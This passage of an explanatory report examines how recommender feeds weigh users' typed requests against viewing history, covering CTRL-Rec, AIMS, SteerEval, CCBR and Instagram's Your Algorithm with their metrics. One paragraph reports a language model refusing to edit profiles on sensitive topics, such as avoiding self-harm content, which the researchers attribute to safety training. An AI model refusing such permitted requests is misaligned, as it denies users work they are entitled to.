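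Ranks, however, discard the size of the gaps between scores. If thousands of movies have nothing to do with a request, tiny differences in their request scores will still spread them over thousands of places, while a perfect match and a mediocre one may get adjacent ranks. Combining ranks makes a weight easier to interpret, but a designer would still need to check how that weight affects actual recommendations.

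### Where the request score comes from

The formula needs a request score for every item it ranks, and people cannot supply those scores, so Carroll and colleagues simulated them with language models. One model summarized each movie in MovieLens, a public dataset of about 32 million ratings of some 87,000 movies. A second model read the rating histories of sampled users and invented requests they might make. These requests fell into ten categories, including asking for something short tonight, permanently ruling out some kind of content, and wanting to learn to appreciate something unfamiliar.

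A third model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rated how well randomly chosen movies matched each request on a scale from one to five. The researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, which gave finer distinctions than using only its top answer. This produced 220,000 training examples.

Asking a large model for such judgments whenever someone types a request would be far too slow, because each item needs a separate query and a large platform may have billions of items. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained two smaller encoders, models that turn text into a list of numbers, to approximate the judgments. One encodes the user and the request, and the other encodes the item:

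*v*(*u*, *i*, *r*) ≈ *f*(*u*, *r*) · *g*(*i*)

The dot means the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Since *g*(*i*) does not depend on the request, the system can compute it for every item in advance. A new request then takes one encoding and a fast multiplication. For ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the researchers estimate that this method is at least 100 million times as efficient as querying the large model directly. In an earlier workshop version, Carroll and colleagues also reported that the method outperformed simple embedding-based retrieval, which matches a request to items by the general similarity of their texts.

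The request score is a small model's approximation of a large model's estimate of a person's wishes, so raising its weight gives the person more control only to the extent that the score reflects those wishes. For example, if a person asks for fewer disaster videos and the large model counts a local flood warning as one, raising the request weight will push the warning further down.

### When retrieval finds nothing that fits

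The two-encoder shortcut also lets a system use the request during retrieval, which matters because no request weight can promote an item that retrieval missed. Suppose someone asks for pottery and retrieval returns 200 videos, none about pottery, each with a request score of 0.05. The additive rule adds 0.05 × *w* to every video's score, so their order stays the same for any *w*.

In practice the scores would differ slightly, and a very large weight would then magnify differences that mean little. A cooking clip with a nice bowl might come first. Similarly, in one of CTRL-Rec's sample results, the request "movies with a green ogre" returned *Shrek 2* and *Shrek*, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. The researchers had set the weight at 0.995 and used no viewing history, so past behavior can't explain the last three. The system had to return five movies, and few fit the description.

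When a feed doesn't reflect a request, the cause may therefore be too few matching candidates rather than a low weight on the request. Guo and colleagues address both problems on Instagram. They fetch extra candidates for a requested interest and add ranking terms that help those candidates compete before the person has built up much relevant history.

### Filters, strict priority and reserved places

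A system can also apply a request as a hard filter, which removes every item whose request score falls below some cutoff, however high its base score. Filters suit requests to see none of something. In the example, a cutoff of 0.2 removes both flood clips, including the gripping one that stayed on top with a weight of 0.5. But with a filter, a high base score can't make up for an error in the request score. The filter also removes the local flood warning, which a high enough base score might have kept under a soft weight. A filter also removes too much if the person asked for fewer disaster videos and would have been happy with an occasional one.

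Xu and colleagues use both methods in Shape Your Feed, deleting items below a cutoff and then ranking the rest with the blended formula. Guo's system also applies a strict topic test during retrieval and can use the same topic score as one factor in ranking.

Under strict priority, the system sorts items by how well they fit the request and uses the base score only to break ties. If request scores are continuous, ties are rare and the user's history has almost no effect. A designer who wants behavior to matter would group items into broad bands, such as "fits" and "does not fit", and rank by base score within each band. The additive formula gives the same ranking as these two bands if the request score can only be 0 or 1, base scores stay between 0 and 1, and *w* is greater than 1. Under those conditions, a difference in fit always outweighs a difference in base score.

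A topic that someone adds on Instagram stays in their profile whatever they watch later, but the system still ranks videos on that topic against others for a place in the feed. The topic may therefore have only a modest effect on what the person sees.

Guo and colleagues' system can reserve a few of the top positions in the feed for items that match a recent request, so those items don't have to compete on predicted engagement. This guarantees that they appear if retrieval has found any. The rest of the feed can still follow predicted engagement. This works well for someone adding an interest in pottery, but it helps much less for someone trying to escape flood clips, because putting two pottery videos at the top doesn't remove the flood clips below them.

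### Four measures of dominance

Because these methods work so differently, asking whether the request or the behavior dominates can produce several answers about the same feed. Four measures are useful:

- **Weight:** the value of *w* or α in the formula, adjusted for how widely the scores vary.
- **Pairwise decisions:** the proportion of conflict cases in which the item favored by the request ranks above the item favored by the history.
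- **Share of the feed:** the proportion of the items shown that fit the request or, for a suppression, that violate it.
- **Duration:** how long the effect lasts after the person makes the request.

A feed can score high on one measure and low on another. Suppose retrieval supplies 200 videos, six of them about pottery, and *w* is large enough to place all six at the top. The ranking then follows the request in every pairwise conflict. But if the person watches 60 videos that evening, only a tenth are about pottery, and they may reasonably conclude that the app ignored their request.

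A measure based on pairwise decisions should leave out pairs on which the request and the history agree, since any system would appear to follow the request on these. The share of the feed that matches the request should be compared with the share the person would have seen without it, since some of the pottery videos might have appeared anyway. One of Guo and colleagues' production measures counts how many people with a declared interest receive at least 5% of their recommendations on such interests. This checks that requests affect a noticeable part of the feed, but a person can meet the threshold while 95% of their recommendations are on other topics.

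How long a request stays effective can vary even if nobody changes the request or its weight. Suppose the person in the example keeps watching flood clips and the base score of clip A rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The threshold weight for the pottery video then rises from 0.3125 to 0.5625, so a weight of 0.5, which was enough on the first day, is now too low. Some systems also reduce the request weight over time, which would make it fall below the threshold sooner.

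### How CTRL-Rec performed

Carroll and colleagues tested their method in two ways. The first, a reachability test, measures how far a set of controls can move someone's recommendations toward a chosen target. They picked random pairs of MovieLens users and generated ten engagement-based recommendations for each user. The task was to make the first user's list resemble the second's, either with only genre and decade filters, like those on the movie site Letterboxd, or with such filters and written requests combined.

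In the second version, a language model played the user. It compared the current list with the target, wrote a request, looked at the result and tried again, up to three times. The researchers kept the request that produced the list closest to the target, based on the average numerical representation of the movies in each list.

Filters alone closed much of the distance, but CTRL-Rec did better at every starting distance. It removed about 30% of the remaining distance when the lists started similar and up to about 45% when they started further apart. The proportion of movies shared with the target list also mostly rose, though it was often zero. The simulated user could see the list it was aiming for and kept its best attempt, so these results estimate what the controls make possible. A person with only a vague idea of what they wanted would probably benefit less from the controls.

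The second test involved 19 Letterboxd users, recruited through social media, university Slack channels and personal connections. Each spent eight minutes looking for ideal recommendations using only genre and decade filters, and another eight using the filters plus CTRL-Rec; the order varied. The recommendations drew on each participant's Letterboxd ratings. Participants could mark a movie as "Interested" or "Watched", and they rated each version from one to seven.

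| Measure | With CTRL-Rec | Filters only | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Able to express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Effort required | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Share marked "Interested" | 0.16 | 0.14 | No |
| Share marked "Watched" | 0.05 | 0.15 | Yes |

The improvement in expressing preferences is large, and the evidence for it is strong (*p* = 0.0002). The evidence on control and satisfaction is weaker (*p* = 0.046 for both, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Participants also knew which version had the new text box, and some knew the researchers personally, so novelty or goodwill may have raised the ratings.

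The researchers conclude that CTRL-Rec improved control and satisfaction "without reducing engagement". They base this on the share of movies marked "Interested", where the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.825). A comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so a moderate loss or gain in engagement could easily have gone undetected. The small advantage in the table mostly disappears if we exclude movies that participants had already watched, with roughly 17% marked "Interested" with CTRL-Rec and 16% without.

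The button also probably did not measure the kind of engagement that matters to a feed. Participants were searching for movies they would like, and pressing "Interested" recorded an intention to watch. They did not have to choose between a documentary and a more tempting video. The result is therefore closer to a comparison of two stated preferences, one typed and one expressed with a button.

It is also unclear how much weight the request received. The study used a request weight of 0.995, and the appendix repeats this number with a reference to the additive formula. Read literally, that formula gives the request slightly less weight than predicted engagement, since the researchers combined ranks and the two lists have equal ranges. But the researchers also describe their method as interpolation, which normally means the blended form. In that case, the request received 99.5% of the weight,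 and one place in the request list would count as much as 199 places in the engagement list. In a catalog of 87,000 movies, moving a movie from the bottom of the engagement list to the top would then count only as much as moving it about 437 places in the request list.

The second reading seems more likely, because a value so close to one is an odd choice for a nearly equal mixture. If it is right, participants were using something close to a search engine, and their ratings mainly ranked movies that fit the request about equally well. Under either reading, the study suggests that people like being able to type requests, but it can't show how strongly a feed should follow those requests, because the researchers tested only one weight with these users.

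### Who sets the weight

On most platforms, the operator decides how much weight each signal gets. Carroll and colleagues note that companies usually choose these weights through A/B tests, showing different versions of a feed to randomly selected groups and comparing the results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the tests that inform a launch typically run for one or two weeks and track measures such as clicks, views and quality.

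Choosing the request weight *w* by its effect on engagement almost inevitably favors behavioral signals over the request. If the base scores predict engagement accurately, ranking by them alone produces the most engagement possible from a given pool of candidates. Placing the pottery video above the flood clip lowers the expected engagement in that position from 0.60 to 0.35. A team rewarded for engagement would see the loss in its results and reduce *w*.

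If a request reveals an interest missing from the person's history, an engagement test would support giving the request a positive weight. For example, a newcomer to pottery may watch more once the app knows about the interest. But the test would support that weight only as far as requests help predict what people will watch. When someone asks for fewer flood clips but would still finish every one, the request is a poor predictor of their viewing, and the weight that maximizes engagement in their case is zero or negative.

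The economist Tom Cunningham argues in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that platform leaders care most about long-term retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a good deal of engagement to improve it. Teams often receive short-term engagement targets because these are easier to measure. Writers with experience at large platforms also argue in Lawfare that engagement alone doesn't explain how companies design their ranking systems. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms already accept some loss of engagement to show higher-quality content.

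Two examples show how a short test can mislead. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from the rankings of a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. A two-week test would have counted against the quality terms in both cases. Request weights might follow the same pattern, so there is good reason to test them for longer, but evidence about quality terms doesn't establish that they will.

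A company would need many large experiments lasting months to find the weights that maximize retention, but in practice it can try only a few combinations. Using existing data instead introduces bias, because people who behave differently on the app also differ in ways the company can't observe.

The benefits of following requests are also harder to measure than the drawbacks. Most ranking controls are used by only a few percent of people, so an average over all users hides most of the effect. If 2% of users write requests and their satisfaction rises by 10%, the overall average rises by 0.2%. Satisfaction surveys rarely detect changes that small. An internal Facebook document described its measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A platform could avoid the dilution by randomizing the request weight only among people who have made a request.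 Asking them later whether the feed did what they wanted would measure something closer to the purpose of the control.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) shows mathematically that users benefit when a system gives more weight to signals that reliably indicate what people value and that it can predict with little error. By this standard, a considered request deserves a high weight only if the request score is accurate. That accuracy may be hard to achieve. One platform at Cunningham's workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers to surveys about individual items. The paper also considers how easily creators can manipulate a signal. If requests became influential, creators would have a reason to fill their captions with popular topics.

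Platforms could also let people set the weight themselves, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. One participant in their study wrote a detailed request, then deliberately made it vaguer because, she said, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want." A slider would have let her keep the detail but give the request less weight. However, the midpoint of a slider that changed α would mean little to most people, for the same reason that equal weights can mislead an engineer. A setting such as "about a third of my videos" would be easier to understand, but it describes the makeup of a whole feed, and CTRL-Rec scores one item at a time and does not handle such requests.

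## Tests of language-model recommenders when request and history conflict

CTRL-Rec keeps the request and the history separate until a formula combines them, so an engineer can read and change the weight given to the request. Some newer recommenders give both to a language model at once, and nobody sets a weight between them. Researchers can find out how the model balances the two only by testing it on cases where the request and history conflict.

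### One input and no request weight

In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 studies and describe systems in which the language model itself produces the recommendations. The model's input includes the person's preferences, past behavior and candidate items, as text or as short codes that stand for items.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Misleads*, a study from Duke University and Meta, test a design of this kind. Each item has an identifier made of three codes, and each code has 2,048 possible values. The model reads the request *q* and the history *H*, then predicts the codes one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. An item's score is the sum of three log probabilities:

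score(item) = log *p*(code 1 | *q*, *H*) + log *p*(code 2 | *q*, *H*, code 1) + log *p*(code 3 | *q*, *H*, codes 1 and 2)

The highest-scoring items make up the list, so one model does both retrieval and ranking. The formula has no separate base score or request score, and no *w* to increase when people complain that the feed ignores them.

The model learns from clicks how much weight to give the request and the history. Engineers train it on past requests, the histories that preceded them and the items people then clicked, adjusting it to make those items more probable. This training favors the history if people mostly clicked items like those they had clicked before, whatever they typed, and favors the request if their clicks followed what they typed. The balance can vary between requests, which makes it more flexible than a fixed weight but harder to inspect.

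### A pork-ribs video and a vegetarian dinner

Yin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who once watched a video about braised pork ribs and now asks for a vegetarian weeknight dinner that takes under 30 minutes. Because the video suggests a taste for slow-cooked meat, the model raises a three-hour beef stew in its ranking and lowers the 20-minute chickpea pasta that the user wants.

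To see how often single events have such effects, the researchers took 1,600 training requests and blanked out the events in each history one at a time, 47,972 in all. They tested two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). An event's influence is how much the model's predictions change when the event is blanked out. Its usefulness is how much it raises the score of the item the person went on to click. Usefulness is negative for an event that lowers that score, like the pork-ribs video.

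An event's influence on the predictions barely correlated with its usefulness (0.045 for Llama and 0.002 for Gemma). The most influential event in a history was hardly more likely to be helpful than one picked at random, so a system can't clean up a history by removing whatever affects the predictions most. Identifying the helpful events requires knowing what the person clicked, which engineers know for old requests but not for new ones.

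Removing a harmful event doesn't always help either, because it can also raise a competing item's score. For requests where the model had left the clicked item out of its top ten, the researchers deleted the event whose removal raised that item's score most. In 11.8% of these cases for Llama and 16.7% for Gemma, the competitor at the edge of the top ten gained more than the clicked item did. The deletion brought the clicked item into the top ten in only 1.08% of cases for Llama and 1.50% for Gemma, which suggests that a single misleading video rarely decides the outcome.

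Their training method, called AIMS, uses the deletions to set a target:

1. Take the training requests for which the clicked item is already in the top ten, and note the competitor in eleventh place.
2. Delete each event from the history in turn. Keep only deletions that raise both the clicked item's score and its lead over the competitor.
3. Record the largest lead that any of these deletions produces.
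4. Train the model on the complete history until it comes close to that lead, by pushing down the competitor's score.

Suppose the pasta leads the stew by 0.20 with the full history and by 0.45 without the pork-ribs video. The training target is then a lead of 0.45 with the video still in the history. An increase of about 0.25 was typical, and it multiplies the ratio of the clicked item's probability to its competitor's by about 1.3. After training, the model still uses the whole history, with nothing deleted.

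In every comparison across six models and three datasets, models trained with AIMS put clicked items in the top ten more often than models given the same amount of ordinary training. The relative gains ranged from 4.0% to 10.9%. The absolute numbers on Meta's industrial data are small. For the smaller Llama model, the rate rose from 6.9% to 7.2% of requests.

### How much of the violation comes from history

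About a quarter of the industrial test requests named a content category. Yin and colleagues used a fixed program to extract the category and the platform's labels to judge whether each item fit. They counted a request as a conflict if at least half of the labeled items in the person's history fell outside the category. By this definition, 84% of the category requests, or roughly a fifth of all requests, were conflicts. The definition is broad, since it counts a recipe request from someone who has been watching football as a conflict, even though the request doesn't contradict their history.

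The table shows how often the ten recommended items violated the request in these conflict cases. It also shows how many percentage points each training method added to or subtracted from the proportion of clicked items in the top ten, compared with ordinary training. Each cell gives Llama first and Gemma second.

| Training | Top-ten slots violating the request | Change in clicked items found, conflict | Change in clicked items found, no conflict |
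|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with history | 29.0% / 25.4% | – | – |
| No history | 20.5% / 18.6% | +0.19 / +0.24 | −0.42 / −0.55 |
| History left out half the time | 22.8% / 19.7% | +0.14 / +0.19 | −0.19 / −0.27 |
| AIMS | 21.6% / 18.3% | +0.56 / +0.87 | +0.08 / +0.12 |

The row without history allows a rough estimate of how many violations the history causes. Removing the history lowered the violation rate by 8.5 percentage points for Llama and 6.8 for Gemma, which is 29% and 27% of the original rates. The estimate is rough because the models without history were also trained differently, but it suggests that the history's share is closer to a third than a half.

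AIMS lowered violations by 7.4 and 7.1 points, about as much as removing the history did. Removing the history made recommendations worse for people whose past viewing fit their request, while AIMS kept the benefit of the history for them.

The remaining violations must have other causes. An item's three codes may not reveal its category, the model may misread the request, or the labels may be wrong. Conflict requests may also be harder regardless of history, perhaps because people with conflicting histories ask for less common things. With ordinary training, Llama produced violations in 8.4% of slots when every labeled item in the history fit the requested category, and in 32.8% when at least 80% of the history fell outside it. This rise cannot all be attributed to history, because the model without any history still produced violations in 20.5% of slots on conflict requests.

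The true violation rates are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only confirmed violations, leaving out items with insufficient labels. They also measured violations on only one dataset, so the finding that most violations remain after removing history needs to be repeated elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a feed can fail to follow a request for reasons unrelated to favoring past behavior.

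### The clicked item as the right answer

The requests in this study are search queries from the logs of a large content platform. Someone who searches for a vegetarian dinner wants one now and will probably click on one, whereas a request for fewer disaster videos in a feed applies to many future sessions, when the person may still be tempted to watch a flood clip. The violation test also covers only categories that people asked for, so it includes no requests to avoid a category.

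The researchers treat the clicked item as the right answer in both training and testing, so they measure success by behavior even though they are studying how to follow requests. This matters when people click something they didn't ask for. Among the training requests the researchers analyzed, the clicked item did not match the stated category in 275 cases for Llama and 702 for Gemma, compared with 2,674 and 4,259 cases in which it did.

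The deletion AIMS selected removed a request-violating event from the history about 17 percentage points more often than chance when the click fit the request, but 12 and 11 points less often than chance when the click violated it. The method thus learns to discount a conflicting history for people who clicked what they asked for, and to preserve it for people who didn't. A person who asked for documentaries and clicked a celebrity clip would be teaching the model that the clip was the correct response to the request.

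The instruction-following test in the *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) uses the same standard. It gives the model a request such as "something relaxing" and asks it to predict what the user will click, like or favorite afterwards. This is a sensible way to test a search engine, but if a person makes a request in order to change their habits and then lapses, the test counts the lapse as the right answer.

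### When "does not want" raises the unwanted topic

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on clicks by testing only whether recommendations move in the requested direction, a property it calls steerability. The researchers, from Cornell University and Ithaca College, tested 94 movie topics with ten users each, for 940 scenarios in each direction. Nineteen topics are genres, and the other 75 come from Does the Dog Die, a website where people report potentially upsetting content, such as a dog's death.

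For each user, a language model wrote a short profile from 50 movies in their rating history. The researchers then added a sentence, such as "The user *does not want* to see Mystery movies." The system ranked the same 100 movies, half of which fit the topic, before and after the change.

They measured the result with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen movie that fits the topic ranks higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. AUC is 1 if all the fitting movies come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order is random. With 50 movies of each kind, a change of 0.02 means the average fitting movie moves one place in the list of 100.

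Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of ranking movies. In one, a language model read the profile and each movie's description and predicted a rating. The other ranked movies by how similar their embeddings (lists of numbers like those in CTRL-Rec) were to the profile's.

| Ranking method | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scoring | +0.048 (up 2.4 places) | −0.027 (down 1.3 places) |
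| Embedding similarity | +0.064 (up 3.2 places) | +0.047 (up 2.4 places) |

Embedding similarity worked better when the user wanted more of a topic. When the user wanted less, it raised the topic instead, by nearly as much as language-model scoring raised a topic the user wanted.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has only two numbers, one for disasters and one for cooking. A cooking fan's profile is (0.1, 0.9) and a flood clip is (1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, as CTRL-Rec does, gives the clip a score of 0.1. If the fan adds "does not want disaster videos" to the profile, its embedding becomes (0.4, 0.9) and the clip's score rises to 0.4. The first number increases because the embedding mainly records what a text is about, and a text rejecting disaster videos is still about disaster videos.

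Spotify's researchers independently found the same failure. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes written taste profiles that the company has deployed to millions of listeners. In a controlled test, adding requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of matching tracks in the top 20 from 56% to 74%, but adding "no electronic music" moved the recommendations toward electronic music. The researchers conclude that a system needs explicit reasoning or a filter to handle dislikes.

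Search systems also have trouble with exclusions. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) compares searches such as "male speech" with "male speech without a female voice". The added clause worsened the results of every model in the comparison because it pulled the search toward recordings with the sound it was supposed to exclude. For document search, *E-SENS* (2026) proposes separating the excluded part from the rest of the query and penalizing items that match it. This approach would suit feeds too. For the cooking fan, the system would leave the profile at (0.1, 0.9) and subtract points from anything that resembled a disaster video.

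Language-model scoring did at least lower the ranking of movies on unwanted topics, for 76 of the 94 topics. The average drop was only 1.3 places in a list of 100, which few people would notice. Zhou and colleagues report very high statistical significance for this drop, but they treat the 940 scenarios as independent even though the same ten users recur across them. The effect is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

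Having a language model rewrite the whole profile to reflect the request lowered unwanted topics by 0.038, compared with 0.027 for adding a sentence. The researchers suspect that rewriting works better because it removes statements that contradict the request. Strong phrasing also lowered unwanted topics more than mild phrasing did (0.033 against 0.022), so polite requests may have less effect.

### Niche topics and refusals

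Free text is most useful for requests that no button or slider covers, but the system followed these requests least well. When users asked for less of a genre, its AUC fell by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.017 for content warnings. The AUC for documentaries fell by 0.178, or about nine places. Asking not to see movies in which the dog dies lowered the AUC by 0.001, or a twentieth of one place.

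Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model had misinterpreted the request or lacked information about which movies it applied to. When they added a line to each movie's description stating whether the topic was present, the average reduction grew more than sixfold, from 0.027 to 0.168. For content warnings alone, it grew tenfold. The model could evidently act on "does not want," but short plot summaries seldom include details such as what happens to a dog.

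This may also help explain the violations that remained when Yin's model had no history. A model can't satisfy a request about a property missing from its item data, however heavily it weights the request. Labeling items more thoroughly could help with some requests more than any new training method would. But an operator would have to guess which properties people will ask about, or have a model check items after each request.

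Another obstacle was that the language model sometimes refused to edit profiles or badly misread the topic. This happened especially often with requests to see more content involving prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental health topics, and the researchers attribute it to safety training. They dropped 53 of 128 content warnings because more than a quarter of the responses had such problems. Including them barely changes the average for requests to see less (−0.0169 instead of −0.0168). But a safety rule that reacts to any mention of self-harm could still block a request to avoid it, including from someone who may have an especially good reason to ask.

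### Teaching a model to follow dislikes

*Know-Thy-Not* (2026), a paper on image search, argues that the usual single embedding can't express rejection at all, and that a system needs a separate mechanism for it. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that this is too pessimistic for recommenders whose training includes dislikes.

The CCBR system writes a profile of each user from the content of items they chose, such as movie trailers. It converts the profile to an embedding, which a trained decoder turns into scores for the whole catalog. The researchers edited profiles in several ways and counted how many of the top 20 movies belonged to the edited genre. Deleting every reference to a genre reduced its share, and adding a mention generally increased it, although the shares of common genres such as drama were harder to change.

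The researchers then changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror". A model trained only on profiles of what people liked did not consistently recommend less horror. The researchers trained a second version on profiles that also described what people disliked, based on movies they had rated two stars or lower, and it recommended less horror. Every genre mentioned in the first model's training profiles was one the person liked, so that model had not learned to treat "dislikes" differently.

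This suggests that, in editable profiles, deleting an interest is safer than writing a dislike unless the operator has trained the system on dislikes. For movies, one- and two-star ratings provide that training data. Purchase and listening records contain only positive signals, as Öncel and colleagues note of their fashion and music data, and a short-video feed that relies on completed views similarly lacks negative signals.

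Passing everything through a readable profile also lowers accuracy. On a standard ranking measure, CCBR scored 3% to 6% lower for movies and 9% to 32% lower for songs than the conventional models it builds on. The researchers say CCBR does not significantly reduce performance, which is fair for movies but hard to accept for songs. The editing tests also don't show that a request can override a conflicting history, because the edited text replaces the record of behavior instead of competing with it.

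Lu, Lian and colleagues had earlier trained a model to handle direct contradictions in *Aligning Large Language Models for Controllable Recommendations* (2024). For each user, they took the category that dominated a conventional recommender's suggestions and told a language model to avoid it. An older system called InstructRec recommended more of it. On data from the games store Steam, the category's share of the top ten rose from 53% to 70%. Much like CCBR's first version, InstructRec had been trained on requests for a category but not on requests to avoid one.

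Lu and colleagues trained a model built on Llama 2 with examples of both kinds, and then rewarded it for good lists. Half of the reward for each item depended on the person's predicted preferences and half on compliance with the instruction. In the trained model, the same instruction cut the unwanted category's share from 54% to 6%. The engineers had set the weight between behavior and request during training, where users and auditors of the finished model would have trouble finding it.

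The test was easier than it looks. The researchers never asked the model to avoid the category of the item the person chose next, so obeying the instruction couldn't exclude the right answer. This design leaves out cases such as someone asking for no more shooter games and then buying one.

### Do newer models do better?

Zhou's team used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for scoring, and Yin's team measured violations with models of 8 and 12 billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 are far larger and might follow a request much more reliably. None of these studies tested that, but work on other tasks suggests that the weaknesses have not disappeared in newer models.

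Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent open and closed models repeated their answer after a negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, a model asked what is not the capital of Spain might still answer Madrid. Language-model scoring may therefore share some of the embedding models' trouble with "not".

Chatbots that remember their users show something close to the pork-ribs effect. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), the stored memory records that a user enjoys a lively home and often hosts small reunions. When the user asks for help with a moody cat, the memory makes words such as "reunion" and "lively" much more likely to appear in the answer. Without it, they had almost no chance of appearing. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports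 that personalization consistently degraded the behavior of 13 leading models, mainly because of user profiles. Having the models reflect on their answers removed superficial references to the profile but not deeper effects.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that models including GPT 5.5 became less accurate on math problems each time a user revised their request. A video feed that keeps a person's old requests alongside new ones would give its model a similar task, although recommending videos is very different from solving math problems.

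### What logged data leaves out

All of the recommender studies here are offline tests, in which researchers run a model on stored data and no users see its recommendations. In Yin's data, people could click only what the platform's existing system had shown them. If a new model recommends a better vegetarian dinner that the old system never displayed, the test counts it as a miss. The clicked item was outside the top ten for more than nine in ten requests, but some of those lists may have been good.

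Zhou and colleagues measure steerability without clicks, but their requests come from templates rather than from users. They acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover some requests people might make, such as for "more intellectually stimulating recommendations" or for help limiting themselves to two movies a week. Fazelnia and colleagues likewise say that their test of "more jazz" doesn't measure whether listeners were satisfied.

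Stored histories also stay the same whatever the model recommends. In a live feed, a model that ranks flood clips slightly lower will show fewer of them, so the person will finish fewer, and the next day's history will contain less evidence that the person wants them. Ranking the clips slightly higher will have the opposite effect. Either process could turn a difference of one or two ranks into a large one, or the effect could fade within a day. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left such changes over time out of their benchmark, so measuring them takes an experiment on people using the feed.

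## What deployed feeds deliver after a request

Two studies that Meta published in 2026 include experiments on people using its apps. The more detailed study describes how CLEAR, the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm control, handles a request from the text box to the feed.

### One added interest on Instagram

Suppose someone who has never watched a pottery video types "pottery" into Your Algorithm. According to Guo and colleagues, the system converts the text to a standardized interest and checks whether it is sensitive or breaks Meta's rules. If the interest passes, the system immediately adds it to the person's stored profile. Otherwise, the person sees an error message.

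The system then looks for matching videos in up to four ways. It can search by words, using the interest's name and variations suited to the person's profile. It can search by embedding, looking for videos whose lists of numbers are close to the interest's. It can start from related videos the person has watched and find others that appeal to the same audience. It can also use a generative model to propose candidates. A newcomer to pottery has no related viewing history, so their first candidates come mainly from the word and embedding searches.

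A small model discards off-topic candidates. The rest compete with the ordinary recommendations, helped by reserved positions near the top and temporary boosts in the early and late stages of ranking.

Without a limit, these steps could fill the feed with pottery. The system keeps a running count of the matching videos each person has recently seen, including those the ordinary recommender chose, and gives views less weight as they age. It promotes pottery less when the count is high and fetches more of it when the count falls. In a six-day randomized test, switching from daily to real-time counting and recalibrating the limits lowered Meta's "flooding-days" measure by 15.4%.

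A request can get pottery videos into the feed, but what the person does next largely determines whether the ordinary recommender keeps showing them on its own. If the person watches them, the recommender learns to supply more. If the person skips them, the system has to keep promoting pottery despite low predicted engagement.

### How demanding the delivery targets are

Among users who viewed more than ten videos after adding new interests that day, the average user received at least one matching video that day for 79.6% of those interests. This measure is easy to meet for people who watch a lot. Someone who added only pottery and then saw one pottery video among 200 would count as a complete success, although pottery made up 0.5% of their feed.

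The second measure is harder to meet with a token response. Among eligible users with a declared interest, 82.6% received at least 5% of their recommendations on such interests. But the measure pools all of a person's declared interests, so someone who listed ten could meet the threshold through only one. A football fan who adds football to their profile may also have met the threshold before adding it.

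Both figures rely on the system's own judgment of which videos match. Meta checked this by having a separate model examine the videos themselves, and that model judged 87.2% of about 10,500 supposed matches to be on topic. If the same error rate applied to new interests, and each had received only one supposed match, the same-day figure would fall from 79.6% to about 69%. Many interests presumably received more than one, so the true figure is probably between 69% and 79.6%.

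To find out how much of this delivery the system's special treatment caused, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to the full system or to one of four reduced versions. Each reduced version removed one more layer than the last:

| Layer removed, in order | Loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted content | No measurable change |
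| Dedicated searches for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All layers | 33.5 points |

If the full version in this test delivered about as often as the production system, roughly 46% of new interests would have received a matching video with every layer removed. This is an estimate, because the test used a slightly narrower definition of delivery. It suggests that ordinary recommendations already served nearly half of the requested interests, and that the special treatment delivered a match for about three in five of the rest.

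The total is more informative than the contributions of the individual layers, which depend on the order of removal. Suppose 30 of every 100 new interests need a dedicated search to find any videos, and then need either a boost or a reserved position to get one shown. Removing the boosts first has no effect, because the reserved positions still work. Removing the positions next stops videos from being shown for all 30 interests, so removing the searches last has no further effect. If the engineers removed the searches first, they would attribute all 30 to the searches. Meta's three delivery layers probably overlap in a similar way. Their apparent importance also depends on the measure. When Guo and colleagues counted only the first 16 videos after a request, each layer accounted for 12 to 13 points.

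### More likes and less viewing

A video can match someone's declared interest without the person enjoying it, so Guo and colleagues looked at how people responded to such matches. The table compares these responses with responses to other Reels recommendations and to videos people opened through Instagram's search.

| Response to matching videos | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with search results |
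|---|---|---|
| Likes | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times the rate |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 points higher | 8.4 points lower |
| Viewing time per video | 10% lower | 26% higher |

People also pressed the feed's positive controls 6.44 times for every negative press on matching videos, compared with 2.95 times on other recommendations.

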